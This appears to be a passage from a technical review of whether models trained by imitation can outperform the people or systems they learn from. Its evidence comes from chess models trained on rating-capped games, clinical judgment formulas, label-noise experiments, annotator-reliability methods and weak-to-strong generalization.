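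Whether a model can combine two facts without writing out its reasoning also depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four language models on invented facts. When the two facts came from separate documents, as they do when different people write them, the models did no better than chance. They succeeded when both facts were in the same document, or when one was a real fact from the model's original training. For example, a model taught that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

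*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) suggests that newly taught facts are harder for models to use because fine-tuning changes the answer a model outputs but not its internal representation of the phrase that describes the answer. If a model is taught that someone is now a citizen of Japan, its representation of "the country she is a citizen of" still mostly matches her old country. Three models correctly answered about 30% of two-step questions that relied on a new fact, compared with 51% to 54% for questions that relied on their original knowledge. Most of this gap disappeared when Shi replaced the phrase's representation with the one the model forms when it reads the new entity's name, such as "Japan".

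Abreu and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on invented facts, written in mostly uniform sentences, so their 34% may understate what a model can combine after learning from ordinary text. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial set-ups can produce such failures. Scale also helps, as only the largest models tested in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% on a simple two-step question without written reasoning. Leading models of 2026 can often chain several well-known facts without written reasoning.

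## Chess models trained on players of limited strength

Simulated demonstrators make only the mistakes that researchers program into them, but chess allows similar tests with the mistakes of real people. Every game has an objective result, every regular player has a rating, and researchers can judge single moves with engines far stronger than any human. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) collected the 7.95 billion standard rated games that the free chess site Lichess had published up to June 2026.

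A rating summarizes a player's results. If one player is rated d points above another, the Elo formula gives that player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a related system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Either way, a rating has meaning only relative to the other players in its pool, so a 1500 on one scale can be a different strength from a 1500 on another.

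### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory of transcendence with ChessFormer, a transformer with 50 million parameters. They drew on about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023 to train three models, named ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500. Each model learned from games between players rated no higher than the number in its name.

The models learned to predict the written record of each game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", one character at a time. They were not given the board position, the rules or the players' ratings. The record includes the result of the game, but nothing in training rewarded winning. To play at all, a model has to work out from the moves where the pieces are, much as a person does in blindfold chess.

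To measure the models' strength, the researchers needed opponents with known ratings, so they had three levels of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, play several hundred games on Lichess against the Maia bots, programs trained to imitate human players. From these games, they rated Stockfish level 1 at 1552, level 3 at 1842 and level 5 at 2142, give or take 45 to 59 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At very low temperatures the five attempts are nearly always identical, so a model whose first attempt is illegal usually loses the game.

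At a temperature of 0.001, which is practically greedy decoding, ChessFormer 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 and ChessFormer 1300 reached about 1500. At higher temperatures, they no longer exceeded their rating caps, as expected from the proofs. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

A player rated 450 points above an opponent should score 93%, so ChessFormer 1000's gain is far too large to be a measurement error. The model surpassed every rating in its data, but not necessarily every player, because millions of low-rated accounts are bound to include some strong newcomers whose ratings have not caught up with their ability. ChessFormer 1300's gain of about 200 points depends more on the calibration being right.

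### Where the gain comes from

The researchers had ChessFormer 1000 play 100 games at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. At each of its turns, about 38 per game, they also sampled 100 moves from the same model at temperature 1. They then used Stockfish to estimate the probability of winning after each move, so they could compare the two temperatures in the same positions.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.75 | Temperature 0.001 |
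|---|---|---|---|
| Expected winning probability | 37.8% | 38.8% | 39.95% |
| Plays Stockfish's best move | 22.6% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| Plays one of the best three | 44.0% | 47.8% | 54.3% |
| Plays one of the best five | 56.3% | 60.4% | 66.9% |

The improvement of about two percentage points is an average per move, so it adds up over a game. Most of it comes from a small share of positions, and in some of these the expected winning probability rose by more than five points. For example, in one position White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and Black loses a lot of material unless the rook moves to one particular square. At temperature 1 the model spreads its choices over several moves, most of them disastrous. As the temperature falls, it settles on the move that saves the material.

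Even at the lowest temperature, a third of the model's moves were outside Stockfish's top five. ChessFormer 1000 therefore plays like a weak player who blunders less often than other weak players. There is no evidence in the analysis that it found ideas its demonstrators lacked. The analysis covers only one model against one opponent.

The experiment differs slightly from the vote in the theory because the temperature applies to individual characters, not whole moves. Several knight moves, which all begin with N, can together outweigh a queen move that is more common than any one of them. This probably makes ChessFormer somewhat weaker, though nobody has measured by how much.

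### Why ChessFormer 1500 gained nothing

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure of the third model by a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. As evidence, they measured how varied the players' moves were in a position x, using normalized entropy:

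H(x) = −Σ_y f(y|x) · log₂ f(y|x) / log₂ n

Here f(y|x) is the share of players who chose move y, and n is the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players choose all legal moves equally often. In a position with 32 legal moves, if players split evenly between two of them, the result is 0.2.

Most positions after the opening occur only once, so the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, about 2,700 to 3,200 positions for each dataset. The average entropy was highest for players rated below 1000 and lowest for players rated below 1500, as the explanation requires.

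This is weak support because, with only three datasets, anything that changes steadily with playing strength would fit just as well. Common positions come mostly from openings, whereas the blunders that decide games often come later. Entropy is also high when players split evenly between two sound opening moves, even though a vote then has no mistakes to cancel. A more direct measure would be how often the group's most common move is better than its best players' typical move.

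Because the caps set only an upper limit on rating, all three datasets include games by players below 1000, and the average player in the third is well below 1500. A model that plays at 1500 after training on those games has probably still cancelled some errors, but not enough to surpass the best players in the dataset.

Another possible explanation is that all three models ended up close to 1500 because they were small and played blind, regardless of which players they learned from. Badanin's tests are evidence against the simplest form of this idea. He ran 1,000 games against Stockfish at a fixed strength for each of two models, ChessFormer 1500 and Chess-GPT, an earlier model of the same size that also reads game records character by character without seeing the board. ChessFormer 1500 rated 1733 on his scale and Chess-GPT 1873. His own model scored 86.5% against ChessFormer and 75.1%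 against Chess-GPT, which implies a similar difference of about 130 points. So a blind model with 50 million parameters can play considerably better than ChessFormer 1500 does. But the two models were trained on different games, and perhaps not equally thoroughly, so the comparison does not show that diversity is the cause.

### The Maia bots

The Maia bots are a second set of models with known demonstrators. Their success also inspired ChessFormer because, according to Zhang and colleagues, a bot trained only on games by players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently played at around 1500. Maia Chess' *maia v1* describes nine networks, each trained on 12 million games from one rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Unlike ChessFormer, these networks receive the board position as input.

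Their makers say that each bot plays above the band it learned from. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, compare playing the lowest bot to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The bots' own ratings support this for the lower bands but not for the highest:

- Maia 1 learned from players in the 1100s. In 2024 its rating on Lichess was 1459 in blitz, where each player has a few minutes, and 1578 in slow classical games.
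- Maia 5 learned from players in the 1500s. In the same year Lichess showed 1662 for it in rapid games, and Lichess showed 1686 in bullet, the fastest kind.
- Maia 9 learned from players in the 1900s. Its blitz rating on Lichess was 1644 in 2024, and Lichess showed 1686 in April 2026. A post on Lichess' *Arduino Team* page put it at 1728 in classical games.

The lowest bot is thus at least 260 points above its band, the middle one is 60 to 90 points above, and the highest is at least 170 points below. From Maia 1 to Maia 9, the demonstrators' ratings rise by 800 points, but the bots' blitz ratings rise by only about 200. These comparisons are rough because Lichess keeps separate ratings for each speed and people who play a bot repeatedly may learn to exploit its habits. But such exploitation should lower all the bots' ratings, so it would not easily explain why the lowest bot is above its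 band and the highest is below.

The ChessFormer experiment used the Maia bots to calibrate Stockfish, so its ratings are less certain than the margins of error that Zhang and colleagues give would suggest. Maia 1's blitz and classical ratings differ by more than 100 points, though this gap is still far smaller than ChessFormer 1000's gain.

Maia 5 outperformed the players it was trained on, while ChessFormer 1500, trained on players of about the same strength, did not. So players around 1500 do make mistakes that a model can cancel. Receiving the board position as input may have helped Maia 5, as may training on a narrow band of players that excluded weaker ones. Still, the decline from Maia 1 to Maia 9 has the same shape as the decline across the three ChessFormers. Stronger players may make fewer random mistakes, leaving fewer for a model to cancel, or their moves may depend on calculating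 ahead, which is hard to reproduce for a network that chooses each move in a single pass. Separating these explanations would require either training larger models with board input on the same capped games or varying the diversity of the players while keeping their strength constant, and Zhang and colleagues did neither.

There is direct evidence that chess players share some mistakes. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen undefended, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. In one position that Anderson and colleagues describe, all the bots trained on players rated below about 1500 predict a tempting but wrong pawn move, while those trained on stronger players don't. A vote among the weaker players would choose the wrong move in that position.

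### Learning from players rated 1800 and above

Badanin's project is the largest test with stronger demonstrators. His model, CHSM8, has 210 million parameters and, like ChessFormer, takes moves as input, not the board position. A chess program filters out illegal moves, so the model cannot lose by breaking the rules. He trained it on 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. He left out the fastest games and games that ended because a player ran out of time. He also cut each game off when the player to move had less than 15 seconds left, which removes many of the errors that people make in a hurry.

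The trained model always played its most likely legal move. In 999 games against Stockfish limited to a nominal strength of 2000, it won 139, drew 283 and lost 577. That is a score of 28%, which the Elo formula converts to a rating of 1837. Its strength reached about 1700 within the first twentieth of training and improved only slowly after that.

Badanin then continued the training on 26 million games in which at least one player was rated 2200 or more. The resulting model had a rating of 1890. The margins of error of the two ratings don't overlap, so the 53-point improvement is probably real, but part of it may come from the additional training rather than the better players. The opponents in these games could be rated as low as 1800, and the model learned from both sides' moves.

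CHSM8's rating of 1837 cannot be compared directly with the minimum rating of 1800 because the two are on different scales. Badanin's scale is based on a strength setting in Stockfish, and he warns that it matches neither Lichess ratings nor those of FIDE, the international chess federation. Even within his scale, ratings predict head-to-head results poorly, because results against one engine mostly reflect how well a model plays against that engine. Chess-GPT is rated 1873, so CHSM8 should score about 45% against it, but CHSM8 scored 75% in 1,000 games.

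The experiment also differs from ChessFormer's in setting a minimum rating for players but no maximum. To transcend its demonstrators, CHSM8 would therefore have to beat the best players on Lichess, some of whom are grandmasters. It is nowhere near that level. A grandmaster would score well above CHSM8's 28% against this version of Stockfish, under any plausible conversion between the rating scales.

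### Models of individual elite players

Finally, Badanin trained 14 copies of the 1890 model, each on the games of one player. Ten of these players were the top ten on the FIDE list in October 2026, led by Magnus Carlsen, and four were historical players such as Bobby Fischer and Judit Polgar. If a model directly acquired the skill of the player it imitates, these copies should have become much stronger, because each was further trained only on the games of one of the best players in history.

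The copies trained on individual players' games had ratings between 1850 and 1910, all within 40 points of the model they started from. Carlsen's copy reached 1903, which corresponds to a score of 36% against Stockfish at 2000. The copy trained on about 20,000 games by Hikaru Nakamura came closest to its player. It predicted 57.2% of his moves in new games, up from 54.0% before the training, but its rating fell by 40 points, the largest drop of any copy.

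Badanin concludes that fitting a particular style more closely makes a model weaker against an engine, but the evidence comes largely from one player. The copies of Vincent Keymer and Anatoly Karpov also became clearly better at predicting their players, by 2.9 and 2.4 percentage points, but their ratings changed by only −3 and +15, which is within the margin of error. Most of the other copies hardly learned to resemble their players, and Badanin calls them mostly failures. Even the most prolific player supplied only about two million positions, compared with 78 billion in the original training. The experiment therefore shows that a few thousand elite games do not make a model elite, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a million such games.

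Even with more data, one reason for doubt is that a strong move may need a strong player to follow it up. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for advice to human players. The researchers trained a network on 256 million positions from Lichess games to predict the moves players of a given rating would make and the results of their games. In 100,000 positions at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400, they replaced a single move and let the network play the rest of the game for both sides.

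The researchers got better results by replacing a move with the one that gave players of that rating the best chance of winning than by replacing it with Stockfish's best move. The difference was more than two percentage points at a rating of 800 and about 0.3 points at 2400. They then tested 20 people in positions where the network predicted an especially large difference. The results confirmed the prediction for players rated below 2000, while the strongest players did just as well with Stockfish's move. A model trained to imitate grandmasters may have the same difficulty with their moves as a club player has with an engine's, because it can copy a sacrifice but not the calculation that justifies it.

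In the simulations, the chosen moves also did better than the moves people had played, at every rating. This way of improving on human play does not depend on voting, because the network learned from the results of games which kinds of positions people go on to win. However, the recorded results act as a reward, so the method goes beyond pure imitation. The same network also played out the simulated games, which may have made its recommended moves look better than they were.

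### Seeing the board

Models that learn from human games can exceed CHSM8's level. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to ChessFormer, introduced a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The paper uses this design for Maia-3, a 79-million-parameter model trained on Lichess blitz games at all skill levels. Maia-3 takes both players' ratings as input and predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia bots.

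Monroe and colleagues do not report how strongly Maia-3 plays, but Badanin included it in his tests. He set both players' ratings to 2800 to elicit strong play, and Maia-3 reached 2271 on his scale. It scored almost 400 points above his own best general model with a network less than half the size. Some of the difference may come from the rating input and some from having the board position as input. The result strengthens the suspicion that ChessFormer 1500's design, and not only its data, limited its strength.

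Maia-3 does not establish whether imitators surpass their demonstrators at this level, because its training games have no maximum player rating and nobody has compared it with its best demonstrators on a common scale.

### Learning from an engine

Some chess transformers learn from a chess engine instead of human players. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had the engine Stockfish evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, which gave 15.3 billion evaluations. They trained transformers to predict these evaluations from the position and the move. To play, a transformer evaluates each legal move and chooses the one it rates highest, without looking ahead at possible replies.

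The largest model, with 270 million parameters, was rated 2299 in a tournament among chess programs. Its teacher, Stockfish, was rated 2711 when playing with the same 50 milliseconds per move it had used for teaching. Given the 412-point difference, the student would be expected to score about 9% against its teacher. The researchers thought the method was unlikely to produce a student much better than its teacher.

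The theory of denoising would suggest this result. A single engine that applies the same method everywhere makes few random errors, so a student has little to average out. The student also adds its own errors, because it must estimate in one pass what Stockfish finds by searching many continuations.

A model's rating depends heavily on its opponents. On Lichess, the same model was rated 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Humans resign lost games that bots would play on, so the model's weakness at finishing won positions matters less against them. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also exploit the model's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. Because one model's ratings can differ by almost 600 points between two pools on the same site, a claim that a model has passed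 its demonstrators by 100 or 200 points is reliable only if both played the same opponents.

Badanin's tests put several of these models on one scale, with the reservation that it measures play against a single engine:

| Model | Learned from | Parameters | Rating against Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1500 | players rated up to 1500 | 51 million | 1733 |
| CHSM8, first stage | players rated 1800 and above | 210 million | 1837 |
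| CHSM8, second stage | games with a player rated 2200 or above | 166 million | 1890 |
| Maia-3, ratings set to 2800 | players of all levels | 79 million | 2271 |
| Smallest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish's evaluations | 9 million | 2403 |
| Largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish's evaluations | 270 million | 2505 |

The nine original Maia bots have about 92 million parameters between them, or roughly 10 million each. The transformer in the second-last row is almost the same size as one of these bots, but it learned from engine evaluations and plays far better, even without search. So Maia 9 doesn't play worse than its demonstrators because of its size. It seems more likely that a network learns less from human moves than from evaluations. A recorded game shows one move per position, chosen by someone who may be wrong, while Stockfish's evaluations also show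 how bad each alternative is.

An engine can also learn from a stronger version of itself. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, trains a neural network on games that the network plays with the help of a search. The search improves the network's choices, and the network learns to imitate them. The trained network may still play worse than the earlier network did with search, but adding search to it produces a stronger player to imitate in the next round. Monroe and colleagues trained a transformer on games from such a process. It chose moves by its own evaluations, without search, and rated 2466 in a tournament where the largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues rated 2299. This kind of progress requires a search that reliably improves on the network, which records of human games do not provide.

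### Imitation as a first stage in Go and StarCraft

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began as a network trained to predict human moves in about 30 million positions from games by strong amateurs on an online server. It predicted 57% of the moves correctly. DeepMind then trained a copy of the network further by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had only been trained to imitate people.

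In the final program, the imitating network still suggested moves for the search to examine, and it did this better than the stronger network. The researchers attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Variety among demonstrators therefore helped AlphaGo even without a vote, because the search could identify the good suggestions.

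AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, gives a clearer measurement of the first stage, imitation of human games. In 2019 it was trained on 971,000 games by players in roughly the top 22% of the ranking, then on a smaller set of games won by much better players. With imitation alone, it played better than 84% of ranked players, which put it slightly above the weakest players in its main dataset and far below the best. After reinforcement learning in a league of competing versions of itself, it ranked above 99.8% of players.

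## Studies of models trained on fallible labels

Decades before neural networks could imitate chess players, psychologists found that a simple formula trained on one person's judgments could be more accurate than that person. Their experiments and later ones used labels, which are single judgments about a case, such as a diagnosis. As in distillation, the demonstrators are called teachers and the model is called the student. Researchers who know the true answers can measure how much more accurate the student is than its teachers and which of their errors it repeats.

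### Formulas fitted to clinicians' judgments

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each used 11 personality-test scores to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression to predict the psychologist's ratings from the test scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The table gives the correlations of the psychologists' ratings and the regressions' predictions with the diagnoses, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

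| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Average formula fitted to one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Formula fitted to the average rating of all 29 | 0.33 |
| Average rating of all 29 | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate formula fitted to one psychologist | 0.43 |
| Best linear formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

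Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they were built to imitate. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

A model of a single demonstrator achieves transcendence by outperforming that person, which Goldberg observed 25 times. When all 29 psychologists are treated as the demonstrators, neither their average rating nor the formula fitted to it was as accurate as the best psychologist. One formula was more accurate than every psychologist, but nobody could have identified it without knowing the diagnoses. Goldberg found that neither a psychologist's consistency nor their agreement with the group reliably identified the best one to imitate.

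### Why the formula is more accurate

People who see the same case twice may rate it differently because they are tired, bored or distracted, but a formula applies the same weights every time. Regression also averages out much of the inconsistency in the ratings, because no set of weights can reproduce random variation across hundreds of cases.

Goldberg used an equation that separates this gain from a possible loss:

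r_judge = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

Here r_judge is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth. R_e measures how well the best linear formula predicts the truth, and R_s measures how well the judge's own formula predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high if the judge's weights suit the task. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, and it is positive if the judge has useful knowledge that a linear formula cannot express.

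The formula follows the judge's weights perfectly but lacks the extra knowledge, so its correlation with the truth is

r_formula = G · R_e

For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's correlation is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Inconsistency (R_s) reduces the psychologist's correlation to 0.24, and the extra knowledge (C) adds back almost 0.05.

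The average of 29 ratings is already much more consistent, with an R_s of 0.89. A formula fitted to it gained only 0.04 from greater consistency and lost 0.05 in knowledge, so it did slightly worse than the average it imitated.

When C is zero, the formula's correlation equals the judge's divided by R_s. The formula's correlation is therefore 25% higher than the judge's if R_s is 0.8, but only 5% higher if R_s is 0.95. Consistency helps most when the judge is erratic, and it cannot help a judge whose weights are useless.

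### How much of the judge's skill the formula needs

The formula might succeed because it captures an expert's subtle sense of how much each piece of information matters. Dawes tested this idea in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), using results from five studies. For each task, he and his colleague Corrigan had built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the sign of each weight so that, for example, higher test scores always counted in a student's favour. They also tried weighting every piece of information equally.

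| Prediction | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
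| Values of shapes in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Formulas fitted to the judges beat the judges in all five studies, but formulas with equal weights did even better. In four of the studies, even random weights did about as well as the judges' weights or better. The useful information in the judges' decisions was therefore mostly whether each measure should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes explains that the exact weights often matter little. For example, if two measures x and y are uncorrelated and equally variable, the formulas x + 2y and 2x + y have a correlation of 0.8.

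The advantage of equal weights also shows that the judges weighted some information badly and that the formulas copied their mistakes. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who warned that if judges share a misconception about the value of some information, a formula that simulates them will weight it wrongly too.

### Later meta-analyses

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task settings in 78 papers. The judges' average correlation with the truth was 0.55, and the average for formulas fitted to their judgments was 0.64. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers calculated it from the equation above instead of testing the formulas on new cases. The formulas had a larger advantage when the judges had less expertise and no opportunity to learn the task.

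*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies in which judges received feedback, because people rarely get it in real decisions. The formulas outperformed the judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by an average of 0.07. They beat novices by 0.12 but experts by only 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10), so inconsistency may not have made the experts less accurate. A second analysis, which corrected for measurement error on a slightly smaller set of tasks, found a larger gain over experts (0.22) than over novices (0.17). It is therefore unclear how much the effect depends on expertise.

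In medical tasks the average gain was 0.00. One of these tasks came from a study by Einhorn, in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsies of 193 patients. Dawes reports that their ratings had almost no correlation with survival time. Imitating the ratings more consistently did not help, and Kaufmann and Wittmann give the formulas' gain as −0.01. Yet the features that the pathologists had recorded did predict survival when Einhorn fitted a formula to survival times, so the data contained useful information that a formula could not learn to use from the pathologists' overall ratings.

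In 1979, Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers were right about 74% of the firms, and the linear formulas that imitated them were right about 72%. Many of the financial ratios had extreme values that distorted the formulas. After Goldberg rescaled the ratios, 72% of the new formulas beat the officers they imitated. A model can therefore do worse than the people it imitates because it cannot represent what they know. The simplest method was also the most accurate, as a firm's ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

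### Networks trained on mostly wrong labels

Neural networks can express far more than a linear formula, including a teacher's mistakes, so they might memorize wrong labels. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) tested this with handwritten digits. Before training, a fixed share of the labels were each changed to a randomly chosen wrong digit.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correct labels and added up to 100 random ones for each. In the most extreme case, about 11% of the labels were correct, counting random ones that were right by chance, which is barely more than the 10% expected from guessing.

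| Images | Correct training labels | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Guan and colleagues | 100% | 99.0% |
| Digits, Guan and colleagues | 50% | 97.7% |
| Digits, Guan and colleagues | 20% | 91.8% |
| Digits, Rolnick and colleagues | 11% | 91% |
| Photographs in 10 categories | 18% | 85% |
| Photographs in 1,000 categories | 17% | 70%, with five guesses allowed |

The teacher in the third row is wrong 80% of the time, while the student is wrong 8% of the time. As with the random mistakes in Proposition 3, the student does better because it always picks the most likely answer. A perfect imitator of this teacher would give the right digit a probability of 20% and each wrong digit about 9%, so the right digit would still be the most likely.

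In Guan and colleagues' experiment, each image had only one label, so the network had to average out errors across similar images, as the classifier did in Zhang and colleagues' toy model. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the weight updates from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel out, while those from correct labels point in a common direction.

Networks still need more training labels when the labels are noisier. Guan and colleagues calculated that 60,000 labels that are right 20% of the time carry about as much information about the true digits as 1,150 correct labels. In practice, a network trained on the noisy labels did about as well as one trained on 1,000 correct ones. In the experiments of Rolnick and colleagues, a network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were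 fifty. The total number of labels needed rose from 22,000 to 510,000. This roughly fits the rule for near-ties in voting, where halving the right answer's lead quadruples the number of votes needed.

### Errors with a pattern

With 20 noisy labels for each correct one, Rolnick and colleagues also gradually raised the frequency of one wrong digit until it was as common as the right one. Accuracy hardly changed until the two were almost equally common. It made little difference whether the favoured wrong digit was easily confused with the right one.

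Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a matching result for errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. With unlimited data, certain networks become as accurate as possible if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. At this limit, the right label is as common as each wrong one. The limit is 90% for recognizing the ten digits and 50% for a yes-or-no question.

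Beyond that point, the student learns the error. Suppose a teacher labels every 1 as a 7 and every 7 as a 1. By Guan and colleagues' measure, these labels carry as much information as correct ones, because anyone who knew about the swap could undo it. But a student trained only on these labels will learn to swap the digits too. Guan and colleagues therefore state that a network can surpass its teacher "provided the teacher's errors are random".

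### Doctors who disagree about eye disease

Real experts' errors are partly random and only partly shared. Guan and colleagues studied diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it on a five-point scale from photographs of the retina. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time. A doctor who graded a photograph again later repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time.

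The training data were 126,522 photographs graded by 54 ophthalmologists or final-year trainees, most of whom graded only a small fraction of them. For the test, three retina specialists graded another 3,547 photographs and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The researchers removed these specialists' grades from the training data.

A network trained on the doctors' average opinion had an error rate of 23.8%. Another network learned to predict separately the grades that each of 30 doctors, and a composite of the rest, would give. Averaging these 31 predictions reduced the error to 21.9%, and learning how much weight to give each one reduced it to 20.6%. A method that used the doctors' identities only before training, to estimate the correct grade of each photograph to train on, had an error of 23.7%, almost no better than training on the average opinion.

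*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) applied the same idea to two groups of graders. Its network had one output for grades from commercial grading centres and another for grades from ophthalmologists, so training did not have to combine the groups' differing grades into a single target.

Guan and colleagues did not test individual doctors on the specialists' photographs, so they did not show that the network surpassed the doctors who labeled its training data. The rate at which those doctors agreed with each other allows an indirect comparison. If the average doctor is right with probability p, two doctors chosen at random who work independently agree at least p² of the time. The doctors agreed 55.4% of the time, so p is at most √0.554, or about 74%. The best network matched the specialists on 79% of the test photographs, which suggests it was better than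 the average doctor. But the test photographs may have been easier to grade, and the best doctors may have been much better than average.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Language models also learn from paid annotators of very different quality. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each annotator's reliability while fine-tuning the model. They assume that annotator i gives label y to question Q with probability

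βᵢ · P(y|Q) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

Here P(y|Q) is the model's probability for the label, K is the number of possible labels, and βᵢ is the annotator's reliability, between 0 and 1. Under this formula, the annotator answers as the model would with probability βᵢ and otherwise guesses. Training adjusts the model and all the βᵢ together to make the observed labels as probable as possible, without using any answers known to be correct.

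This gives less weight to labels from unreliable annotators. Suppose there are four possible labels, and the model gives a probability of 70% to the one an annotator chose. If βᵢ is 0.9, the label influences the model 96% as strongly as in ordinary training. If βᵢ is 0.1, it does so only 24% as strongly. If the model instead gives the chosen label a probability of 5%, these figures fall to 64% and 2%, so a surprising label has almost no influence unless it comes from a trusted annotator.

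In one experiment, Ghiasvand and colleagues trained models on crowd workers' judgments of whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. They used labels from the 150 workers who agreed most with a reference answer and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, ordinary training reached 84.7% accuracy and REALM reached 92.4%. With all the labels, training on the majority vote reached 84.9% and REALM reached 93.5%. Selecting the best and worst workers made differences in reliability matter more than usual. REALM brought no improvement on a dataset labeled by trained annotators of similar quality. Some workers in the Wikipedia dataset agreed perfectly with the reference, and Ghiasvand and colleagues do not report whether the model beat the best workers.

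In one of the simulations, a model clearly amplified its annotators' errors. Three simulated annotators answered everyday questions about physical objects, each with two options. One annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two were each right 10% of the time, so only about 37% of the labels were correct.

| Model | Trained on correct labels | Ordinary training on noisy labels | REALM on noisy labels |
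|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million parameters | 52.9% | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| 250 million parameters | 67.7% | 46.3% | 65.7% |
| 780 million parameters | 77.8% | 26.3% | 76.5% |

With ordinary training, the largest model was less accurate than the labels it was trained on. Its score when trained on correct labels shows that it could tell the right option from the wrong one, but here it learned to pick the wrong one. The smallest model could hardly do the task, so it could not learn to pick the wrong option.

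REALM avoided this, but the labels alone cannot explain how. With two options, two annotators who are nearly always wrong agree with each other as often as two experts would, so assuming that the one good annotator is unreliable fits the labels better. What the language model had learned before fine-tuning probably favoured the right solution. The researchers also simulated systematic errors, but they gave each annotator a different pattern of errors, so they did not test a misconception that all annotators share.

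### Students that know more than their teachers

Prior knowledge is central to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong pretrained model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the set-up to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a weak model, the teacher, on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a strong model, the student, on those labels. To measure the strong model's potential, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the copy. With teachers about as capable as GPT-2 and students as capable as GPT-4, the students generally beat their teachers but fell short of the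 copies.

This is weaker evidence for transcendence than it may seem. The student also learned from its pretraining text, whose writers are demonstrators too, and many of them know more than the teacher. From the teacher's labels, the student may mainly learn which task to perform. Its gain combines the effect of errors cancelling out with knowledge that the labels never contained, and the comparison with the copy does not separate the two.

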